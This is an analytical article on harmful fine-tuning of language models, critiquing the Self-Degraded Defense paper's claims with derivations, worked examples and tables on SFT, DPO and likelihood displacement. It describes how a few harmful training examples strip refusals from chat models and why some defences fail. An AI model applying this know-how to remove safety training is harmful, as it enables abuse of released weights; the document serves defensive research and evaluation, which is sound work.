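# Does pushing down a model's own safe answers during harmful fine-tuning damage its general competence?

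## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. A fairly small amount can be enough. This training makes the model's original responses, meaning the answers it would have given beforehand (usually refusals), less likely. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) argued in *SDD*, a paper on a protection called Self-Degraded Defense, that pushing down these original responses can also ruin the model's general competence, so that it answers both harmless and harmful prompts with nonsense.

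Suppose a hypothetical model refuses to write a message that would trick a pensioner into giving up her bank details. Someone fine-tunes it on similar requests, each paired with a compliant answer, then tests it on a hundred school science questions with four options each. The model used to get 90 right, and the fine-tuning didn't cover science. If the claim holds in its strong form, the score drops towards 25, which is the chance level (what random guessing earns on a four-option test), and the scam message comes out as gibberish too. If the claim is wrong, the model still gets about 90 and writes a good scam message. A score of 84 would fit neither outcome well, because the damage would be real but would hardly hinder a scammer.

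Defenders have reason to hope that the claim is true. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, loses control over what others do with them, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. Chen and colleagues therefore relax the usual aim of safety training. They do not require the model to refuse, only to produce no harmful answers, and a ruined model would meet that standard. Evaluators have a different concern, because they sometimes fine-tune a model themselves to learn how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands. If the fine-tuned model gives few harmful answers, either its refusals survived or the fine-tuning broke it. If it broke, a more careful run might have produced a model that was both capable and unsafe, and the evaluators could wrongly take the low count as a sign of safety.

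### Refusals as likely answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write in the standard way:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

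Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens. The token in position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with those weights. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$.

For any one prompt, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the others. Each prompt has its own distribution over answers, but the same weights produce all of these distributions, so changing the weights to alter the answers to scam requests could in principle also disturb the answer about ice.

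In this picture, a refusal is just an answer with a high probability. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. These opening words strongly affect whether the answer is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. They also compared the safety-trained and base versions token by token on harmful answers and found by far the largest differences in the first few positions.

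So in these models, harmful fine-tuning may only have to push down a handful of stock openings. That gives some reason to doubt that losing them would make the model worse at chemistry. It doesn't settle the question, because a narrow change in output can still come from a broad change in the weights, and both models are old.

### What harmful fine-tuning does

The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that fine-tunes its own model on data that customers upload. A share $p$ of the data is harmful, and the customer may have included it deliberately or without noticing. At $p=0$ the training is harmless in intent but can still weaken refusals. The company controls the training procedure in this case. The claim addresses the harder case of published weights, where the attacker controls everything.

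The subject became urgent after a finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models on between 10 and 100 harmful examples, gave them 330 new harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the top score rose after fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
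|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

An answer earned the top score only if it fulfilled the harmful instruction. A model that produced incoherent text would have scored low, so these figures are evidence against collapse as the usual result, at least for two models that are now outdated. Qi and colleagues (2024) tracked the same kind of training update by update in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few updates, and the first tokens of the answer again shifted most.

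### Two ways to train, and what each pushes down

Most fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given target answers. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, and for SFT the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

$D$ is the training set of prompts $x$ with target answers $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, and the logarithm is natural. A target token adds about 4.6 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.01, but only about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9, so training pushes hardest on the target tokens to which the model gives a low probability. For a model that nearly always refuses, these are the first words of a compliant answer.

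The refusal does not appear in the formula. Its probability falls only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose that refusals of all wordings have a total probability of 0.97 for some prompt, and training raises the target answer to 0.60. Everything else must then share the remaining 0.40, so the refusals have lost at least 0.57. The formula does not determine how that 0.40 is divided among leftover refusals, other compliant answers and nonsense.

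Preference tuning works on pairs of answers and raises the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The main example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

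Each example in the training set $D$ is now a triple of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction measures how much an answer's probability has changed since then. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When training starts, both fractions equal 1, so the bracket after $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

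Of the two losses, only DPO's has a term that lowers the probability of an answer, $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues show this by deriving the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's weights. One term makes $y_w$ more likely, another makes $y_l$ less likely, and a scaling factor strengthens both when the model ranks the pair wrongly. They also report that a naive version without this factor can make the model degenerate, an early sign that pushing answers down can do harm if nothing restrains it.

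The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected answer's multiplies this ratio by four. Halving the preferred answer's probability and cutting the rejected answer's to an eighth also multiplies it by four and gives the same loss, but both probabilities have fallen and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. Razin and colleagues call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

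The distinction matters for the claim because Chen and colleagues express the goal of harmful fine-tuning as a preference for the harmful answer over the original response. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used plain SFT, which has no rejected answers.

### General competence and forgetting

General competence means performance on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Researchers measure it with benchmarks and by judging the quality of free-form answers. Collapse is a loss of competence so severe that the model performs at chance level or produces meaningless output.

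Models can lose competence even when no one pushes down their refusals. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through training on something new. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) attributes it to overwriting, in which updates that fit the new data can change weights that older tasks depend on. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, measured it after harmless training. They trained models on five tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines, and tested knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension before and after. Three of their models, each with about 7 billion weights, scored as follows (per cent).

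| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

The knowledge test has four options per question, so LLaMA was at chance level after training on harmless tasks such as writing headlines. A drop in competence after harmful fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence for the claim unless it is compared with the effect of a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning. The amounts differ greatly in these early studies. Luo and colleagues trained on 100,000 samples, while 100 examples or fewer were enough to remove the refusals in 2023. Alpaca, which is LLaMA after a round of general instruction training, lost much less. Modern chat models have had far more of this training, which may protect them in the same way, but these results are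 too old and the models too small to establish that.

### Four links to check

The claim is a chain, and it needs every one of these statements to be true:

1. Harmful fine-tuning lowers the probability of the original response.
2. Lowering the original response damages the model's abilities on other prompts.
3. The damage is large.
4. A damaged model is harmless.

The fall in the original response's probability is the easiest part of the claim to accept, given the arithmetic above, and it has also been measured. Huang and colleagues took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned safe answers to harmful questions and trained it further on a sentiment-labelling task mixed with harmful data. The larger the share of harmful data, the higher the loss on the safe answers, meaning those answers became less likely. Accuracy at sentiment labelling barely fell, but this is weak evidence about general competence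 because the model was being trained on that task.

The claim that pushing down a model's original responses damages its answers to other prompts is causal. Refusals and science scores could fall in the same run without one causing the other, since ordinary forgetting could lower the scores by itself. A fair test would compare two runs that change the model by a similar amount, only one of which pushes the original responses down. The effect may also depend on what those responses were. An undefended model, one without added protection against harmful fine-tuning, mostly loses refusals. Self-Degraded Defense first trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so the later attack pushes down fluent prose instead.

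The size of any damage has to be judged against a reference point. In an early measurement from 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples lowered its score on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers from 1 to 10, from 8.00 to 7.46. The lower score was still above the 6.86 of the largest Llama 2 chat model. They also point out that attackers want to keep a model's abilities, since a broken model is of little use to them. An evaluator can account for this with a utility constraint, a rule that a harmful fine-tuning run counts only if general competence stays within a set margin of its earlier level.

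Inferring that a damaged model is harmless is a separate step, because harmlessness depends on what people can do with the model. A model that can no longer explain why ice floats may still write a usable scam message. Anyone who has the weights of a badly damaged model can also keep training it, so the model would have to remain harmless after attempts to repair it.

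## The argument of the Self-Degraded Defense paper, checked step by step

Chen and colleagues give two arguments for their defence. In the first, they start from the objective that harmful fine-tuning maximises and conclude that the original response becomes less likely. The second is a theorem about a simplified classifier, from which they conclude that general competence can fall. Both arguments contain errors. Weaker versions of both conclusions hold, but neither argument shows that pushing down the original responses ruins a model.

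### The relaxed goal

Chen and colleagues require only that a model produce no harmful responses after an attack, because they think refusals are hard to defend once the weights are public. A defender can meet this requirement without protecting the refusals if removing them severely damages the model's general competence, provided that a model damaged this way is harmless.

The defender can choose how the model answers harmful prompts at release, but not the attacker's data or training method. The argument therefore works only if these original responses determine what an attack destroys.

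### The derivation

Let $y_c$ be the harmful response in the attacker's data and $y_o$ the original response to the same prompt $x$. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as making $y_c$ win against $y_o$. They express this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns the scores of two options into the probability that a judge prefers one of them:

$$p(y_c\succ y_o\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_o)}}$$

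Here $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88.

The next step replaces each score with $\log(\pi_*/\pi_\theta)$. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The new symbol $\pi_*$ is the optimal policy, meaning the model that the attacker would ideally end up with. The goal becomes

$$\max_\theta\;\frac{\dfrac{\pi_*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}}{\dfrac{\pi_*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}+\dfrac{\pi_*(y_o\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)}}$$

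The ratio for $y_o$ appears only in the denominator, so a larger value of the whole expression calls for a smaller ratio. Chen and colleagues infer that $\pi_*(y_o\mid x)$ will decrease, which they take to mean that the model becomes less likely to give its original response. They argue that if the original responses are high-quality, the model's general competence also declines. Their defence therefore trains the model to answer harmful prompts with high-quality but irrelevant text.

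### The wrong quantity moves

The optimal policy can't decrease during training, because it is the target. The $\theta$ under "max" means that training changes only the weights of $\pi_\theta$. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likewise explains that in preference training in general, the reward and the reference model stay fixed while the trained model changes. Those two determine the optimal policy, so it stays fixed too.

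The probability $\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$ is in the denominator of its ratio, so the ratio shrinks when this probability *rises*. Likewise, the ratio for $y_c$ grows when the harmful response becomes less likely. Read literally, the formula therefore rewards a model for refusing more. Perhaps this is only a slip of notation, and Chen and colleagues meant that $\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$ falls.

An example with invented numbers shows how far off this is. Suppose the attacker's ideal model gives the harmful response a probability of 0.60 and the refusal 0.10, while the model before training gives them 0.01 and 0.90. The ratios of ideal to current probability are 60 and 0.11, so the expression equals 0.998. If the attack succeeds perfectly and the model matches the ideal, both ratios equal 1 and the expression drops to 0.5, so an attacker who maximised it would leave the refusals alone.

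The argument goes wrong where Chen and colleagues replace the score with the ratio $\pi_*/\pi_\theta$, which they call the most critical step of their derivation. They say that maximising the score and moving the model towards the optimal policy have the same best solution, and infer a "positive correlation" between the score and the ratio. A shared best solution doesn't imply a correlation, and a correlation wouldn't justify the replacement. At the best solution $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_*$, so every ratio is 1 and every answer gets the same score, but the attacker needs the harmful response to score higher than the refusal.

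### The same argument with DPO's reward

A sound version of this derivation exists, and it is the one behind DPO. Rafailov and colleagues start from a goal with two parts: earn a high reward, and don't drift far from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The model that balances these best is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula as the key idea of the method. Solving it for the reward gives

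$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two of them. Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi_*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fit it to the preferences. The changing quantity is now in the numerator and the fixed one in the denominator, the reverse of the SDD paper's arrangement.

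To apply this to harmful fine-tuning, take the model before the attack as the reference. Let $c$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the harmful response, and $o$ the factor for the original response. Then

$$p(y_c\succ y_o\mid x)=\frac{c^{\beta}}{c^{\beta}+o^{\beta}}$$

Only the ratio of $c$ to $o$ matters. Suppose the harmful response starts with a probability of 0.01 and one particular wording of the original response starts at 0.30. With $\beta=1$, the three outcomes below satisfy the attacker equally well.

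| Harmful response | Original response | Ratio of $c$ to $o$ | $p(y_c\succ y_o)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 20 | 0.95 |

The goal implies only that the original response becomes less likely relative to the harmful one, not that its absolute probability falls. Its absolute probability should still fall, for two reasons that don't depend on the faulty derivation. DPO's gradient has a term that pushes down the probability of the rejected answer. And if the model initially gives nearly all its probability to refusals, a compliant answer can only become likely if refusals become less likely. The conclusion that refusals become less likely is therefore probably right, but how far their probability falls and which responses gain it remain open.

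### The loss that attackers use

The argument so far assumes that the attacker compares two answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the attacker's loss, and their threat model lets the attacker use "any data or any loss function". But each example in the attack data they describe has only a harmful prompt $x$ and a harmful response $y_c$, while DPO also needs a rejected answer. An attacker could produce one by first recording the model's refusals, though Chen and colleagues don't describe this step.

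The paper also gives no loss containing $y_o$ for its own attack experiments. It adopts the 2023 safety benchmark of Qi and colleagues, who used plain SFT. Its harmfulness rates for the undefended Llama-2-7b-Chat match theirs to the decimal, so Chen and colleagues either followed the same procedure or reused the numbers. SFT on pairs is by far the most natural reading.

With SFT, the original response $y_o$ is not in the loss and becomes less likely only because the harmful response gains probability. The SDD paper's defence relies on choosing a $y_o$ that the attack will push against, but the SFT loss has no term that pushes against $y_o$ in particular. Changing $y_o$ could still change the outcome, since it changes the weights from which the attack starts, but that would need a different argument.

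### From a less likely answer to lost competence

Even if the original response does become much less likely, Chen and colleagues still need to show that this damages the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Their derivation doesn't show this, because every probability in it is conditional on the same harmful prompt $x$. A lower $\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$ means only that the model is less likely to give this answer to this prompt.

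The Self-Degraded Defense paper gives an example that pairs a question about how to kill a person with instructions for making coffee. If an attack makes those instructions a less likely reply to that question, the model has lost only an irrelevant reply, and it may still explain how to make coffee to anyone who asks. Its general competence suffers only if the change spreads from the harmful prompt to ordinary ones. The change might spread, because the same weights produce both answers, but that depends on how neural networks generalise, which a formula about one prompt can't show.

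Chen and colleagues accept that the attack makes the harmful response more likely, but they expect this only for the prompts in the attacker's data. On other harmful prompts, they expect irrational answers, because the original responses have lost probability. The argument therefore also assumes that this loss carries over to new prompts but the harmful responses' gain does not. Both changes come from the same weight updates, and the paper gives no reason why only one should carry over. The gain clearly did carry over in undefended models, since the two that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples in 2023 then complied with most new harmful instructions.

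Another problem is that the derivation doesn't depend on the "quality" of $y_o$. It applies equally whether $y_o$ is a refusal or a coffee recipe, and a refusal is also fluent, grammatical and sensible. If pushing down good text were enough to ruin a model, ordinary harmful fine-tuning should ruin ordinary chat models, since it pushes down their refusals. Perhaps refusals are too short and stereotyped for their loss to matter, whereas varied prose draws on more of what the model knows. That hypothesis is reasonable and may be the intuition behind the defence, but the derivation doesn't include it, and it would have to be tested by experiment.

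### Invariant and spurious features

The theorem treats a language model as a simple classifier and doesn't involve the probabilities of answers. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) used the same classifier to explain why averaging the weights of two image models often improves performance on unfamiliar data.

The paper's example is a program that sorts pictures of camels, cows and dogs. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, because it indicates the right animal in any picture. Background and fur are spurious features. In the training pictures, all dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand, but these links don't hold in other pictures. If the picture shows a brown dog on grass, the shape counts as a vote for "dog", the fur as a vote for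 "camel" and the background as a vote for "cow". The program picks the animal with the most votes.

The number $p$ measures how unfamiliar the new pictures are. Each spurious feature keeps its link to the right answer with probability $1-p$, and otherwise votes for an animal at random. For a model that uses $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious features, Lin and colleagues derive

$$\text{accuracy}=F_p\!\left(\frac{(1-p)\,n_s+n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}\right)$$

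The numerator is the average lead of the right answer over any particular wrong one. Each invariant feature adds a full vote to this lead, and each spurious feature adds $1-p$ of a vote on average. The denominator reflects the spread of the random votes, which grows with their number. $F_p$ rises with the fraction, so a bigger lead relative to the spread means higher accuracy. This approximation holds for large numbers of features.

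Chen and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model as a weighted average of the original model and a second model $f^*$, the model that harmful fine-tuning would produce if carried to completion. The original model's weight is $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1.

This is a drastic simplification of a language model. It also borrows from a theory whose main result is in the opposite direction. When Lin and colleagues average two equally good models that share no features, the fraction grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because the two tend to make different mistakes. They checked this by combining the outputs of two networks on images of digits with 32 coloured patches as spurious features. At $p=0.7$ the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% separately and 78.6% together. They note an exception when one model is much weaker than the other, and the SDD theorem depends on it.

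### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 of the SDD paper concerns general tasks. According to it, there are some numbers of features for which the fine-tuned model is less accurate than the original, with the original having more invariant and fewer spurious features than $f^*$. To prove it, Chen and colleagues look for numbers that satisfy

$$\frac{v+v^*+2v_{\mathrm{both}}+(1-p)(s+s^*+2s_{\mathrm{both}})}{\sqrt{s+s^*+14s_{\mathrm{both}}}}<\frac{v+(1-p)\,s}{\sqrt{s}}$$

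Here $v$ and $s$ are the numbers of invariant and spurious features in the original model, $v^*$ and $s^*$ are the corresponding numbers in $f^*$, and $v_{\mathrm{both}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{both}}$ are the numbers of each that both models use. The left side describes an even mix of the two models, and the right side describes the original.

The proof tries to show that the left fraction has a larger bottom and a smaller top. The bottom is indeed larger. For the top, Chen and colleagues first replace $v^*$ with the larger number $v$, which is allowed, and then state that it is easy to find numbers for which

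$$2v+2v_{\mathrm{both}}+(1-p)(s+s^*+2s_{\mathrm{both}})<v+(1-p)\,s$$

Subtracting the right side from both sides leaves

$$v+2v_{\mathrm{both}}+(1-p)(s^*+2s_{\mathrm{both}})<0$$

Feature counts can't be negative, and $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so every term on the left is zero or more. The inequality therefore cannot hold, so the proof fails as written.

The theorem's inequality can still hold, because the denominator can grow faster than the numerator. For example, suppose the original model has 10 invariant features and 1 spurious one, $f^*$ has 0 invariant and 8 spurious, the two models share no features, and $p=0.5$. The left side is then $(0.5\times 9+10)/\sqrt 9=4.83$, and the right side is $(0.5\times 1+10)/\sqrt 1=10.5$. A corrected proof could just give an example like this.

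But a smaller fraction doesn't necessarily mean the model is noticeably less accurate. The table shows the formula's results for this example and three others, on a task with three possible answers, where random guessing gives 33% accuracy. In all four examples, $f^*$ has no invariant features.

| Original: invariant, spurious | Spurious in $f^*$ | Shared | $p$ | Fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
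| 10, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 10.5 → 4.83 | about 100% → about 100% |
| 10, 1 | 399 | 0 | 0.5 | 10.5 → 10.5 | about 100% → about 100% |
| 5, 20 | 25 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.57 → 1.42 | 95% → 92% |
| 5, 20 | 25 | 20 | 0.9 | 1.57 → 0.75 | 95% → 72% |

When $f^*$ has 10 invariant features and 8 spurious ones, the approximation predicts a loss of less than one answer in a billion. Counting the votes directly gives no loss, because the mix has 10 votes that are always right and only 9 that can be wrong.

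With 399 spurious features in $f^*$, the fraction returns to its original value, and with more it rises above that value. This complicates the paper's Theorem 1, which applies the same formula to safe answering. Chen and colleagues argue there that safety is likely to decline because $f^*$ has many spurious features. But when the two models share no features, a very large number of spurious features has the opposite effect.

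The last two examples show losses, and the 23-point drop is large. It occurs because averaging gives four times the weight to features that both models use, and in that example all of those features are spurious. So the formula can produce anything from an improvement to serious damage, depending on its inputs.

### Two assumptions that don't fit

The theorem assumes that $f^*$ is almost as accurate as possible on the task in question. Theorem 2 is about general tasks, so $f^*$ should be excellent at them, but the proof works only if it is poor at them. Both can't be true when the two models share no features, because the formula implies that an even mix is never worse than the weaker of its two parts. Mixing in a nearly perfect $f^*$ can therefore reduce accuracy very little. Chen and colleagues presumably mean that $f^*$ is nearly perfect at giving harmful answers and mediocre at everything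 else. That would make sense, but it isn't the assumption they state, and it assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

The other problem is the mixing weight $\lambda$. Lin and colleagues derived their formula for an even split, but Chen and colleagues claim that it sets an upper limit on accuracy for every value of $\lambda$. (They write that an even split minimises this limit, though by their own reasoning it would maximise it.) The claim fails in exactly the cases that the theorem relies on. In the table's example where accuracy drops from 95% to 92%, setting $\lambda$ to 0.9 makes the fine-tuned model almost identical to the original, so it scores about 95%, above the 92% limit. This doesn't matter for showing that a bad case exists, since one can choose an even split. It matters a good deal for real attacks, because a short fine-tuning run on 100 examples plausibly leaves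 most of the original model in place, and in this framework such a model loses very little accuracy.

### What an existence result leaves open

Even with a repaired proof and a better assumption, the theorem would show only that a bad case exists among the possible numbers of features, not that harmful fine-tuning of an actual language model produces it. Checking that would require counting the invariant and spurious features of a model with billions of weights, and Chen and colleagues offer no way to do this. The theorem also sets no minimum for the damage, so a loss of one answer in a billion would satisfy it as well as a collapse would.

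The theorem also doesn't support the design of the defence, because it doesn't involve the quality of $y_o$. Chen and colleagues interpret it to mean that performance tends to decline if the attacker's data are worse than the data needed for general tasks, and they say this directly inspired their method. But a defender can't influence the attacker's data, and SDD changes the original responses instead. The theorem requires the original model to have more useful features and fewer misleading ones than $f^*$. Any capable chat model could meet that condition, whether it refuses harmful requests or gives unrelated answers such as a coffee recipe, so the theorem predicts no difference between a defended model and an undefended one.

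## What happens to the probability of an answer that training pushes down

Harmful fine-tuning, whether by SFT or preference tuning, makes the model's original responses to the prompts in the attacker's data less likely. This is close to a mathematical certainty, and almost any other training on those prompts would have the same effect. Where the lost probability goes is much harder to predict.

### One training step by hand

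A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Adding 1 to an option's logit multiplies its share by about 2.72, and then all the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how SFT and DPO push on the logits. For a one-token answer, a single step changes them by

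$$\text{SFT: }\;\Delta z_i=\eta\,(t_i-p_i)\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\;\Delta z_i=\eta\,\beta\,(1-a)\,(t_i-r_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $t_i$ is 1 for the target (preferred) answer and 0 for all others, and $r_i$ is 1 for the rejected answer and 0 for all others. The output of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss is $a$, which starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as the model learns to separate the two answers, so DPO's push weakens over time.

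Suppose a harmful prompt has three possible outcomes: a refusal at 0.90, the attacker's target answer at 0.02, and everything else at 0.08. An SFT step of size 1 changes their logits by −0.90, +0.98 and −0.08. A DPO step of the same strength, with the refusal as the rejected answer, changes them by −1, +1 and 0. (The strength here is the whole product $\eta\beta(1-a)$, which the example holds at 1.)

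| | Refusal | Target | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| One SFT step | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| One DPO step | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Three SFT steps | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Three DPO steps | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

SFT and DPO have similar effects at first. SFT pushes down every answer other than the one it trains on, in proportion to that answer's probability. The refusal starts at 0.90, so SFT pushes it down at nearly full strength, but the push weakens as the refusal becomes rare. The strength of DPO's push depends only on how well the model separates the two answers in the pair, not on how likely the refusal still is.

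The probability of answers outside the pair also rises, roughly doubling in the first step, although neither method is designed to raise it. This happens because the refusal loses more probability in that step than the target gains. In a real model, answers outside the pair would include other harmful answers, differently worded refusals, and nonsense.

### The original responses must fall on average

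The refusal's fall in this example doesn't depend on the chosen numbers. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ the model afterwards. Averaged over the answers that the old model would have given to a prompt, the change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)\le 0$$

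The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. So any training that changes the model's distribution of answers to a prompt lowers the average log-probability of its original responses to that prompt, though a particular refusal can still become more likely.

Harmful fine-tuning therefore does lower the probability of the model's original safe answers on the trained prompts, but harmless fine-tuning lowers the probability of original answers too. Teaching a model to answer in French, for example, makes its original answers less likely, and nobody expects that to make it talk nonsense. If harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general competence, the cause must be something more specific than this drop in probability.

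The same identity covers all the old model's answers, weighted by how often it gives them, and the preferred answers in a training set needn't be a typical sample of those. It therefore doesn't show that DPO must also lower the probability of the preferred answer, although some researchers have used it to argue this, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

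### How the preferred answer can fall

In the three-outcome table, the target can't become less likely. Each step raises its logit and raises no other, so it gains on every competitor. This holds because the example lets training adjust each logit separately. A real network computes all its logits from shared weights, so a change meant for one answer also moves others. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training step as a product:

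$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

$G$ is the push that the loss applies to the trained example, a prompt $x_u$ with its answer $y_u$. $K$ measures how strongly the shared weights transfer that push to another prompt $x_o$, and $A$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. For long answers, $K$ also depends on the wording of both answers. SFT and DPO have the same $A$ and similar $K$, and differ mainly in $G$.

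An invented example shows how sharing can reverse the intended effect. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, the first running from disagreement to agreement and the second measuring emphasis. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 2) and "Yes" is (2, 1). The model also represents the prompt by two numbers. A word's logit is its first number times the prompt's first number, plus its second number times the prompt's second number. DPO is used to make "No" more likely than "Never". If the word numbers stay fixed, training shifts the prompt's numbers in the direction of "No" minus "Never". That direction is (1, −1), which means more agreement and less emphasis.

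A full step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −3, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +1. Half a step moves the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.53, "Never" from 0.05 to 0.01 and "Yes" from 0.10 to 0.46. This counts as success under the training objective, because "No" goes from 17 times as likely as "Never" to 46 times as likely. But "No" has also lost over a third of its probability to "Yes".

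Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They ran one round of SFT on the preferred one-word answers to prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement, then applied DPO to a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
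|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah; variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. The drop in the last row is huge but benign, because the model only switched to other spellings of "Yes". So a fall in an answer's probability doesn't show that the model has lost what the answer expressed. Similarly, the probability of one wording of a refusal can fall to almost zero while the model keeps refusing with other wordings.

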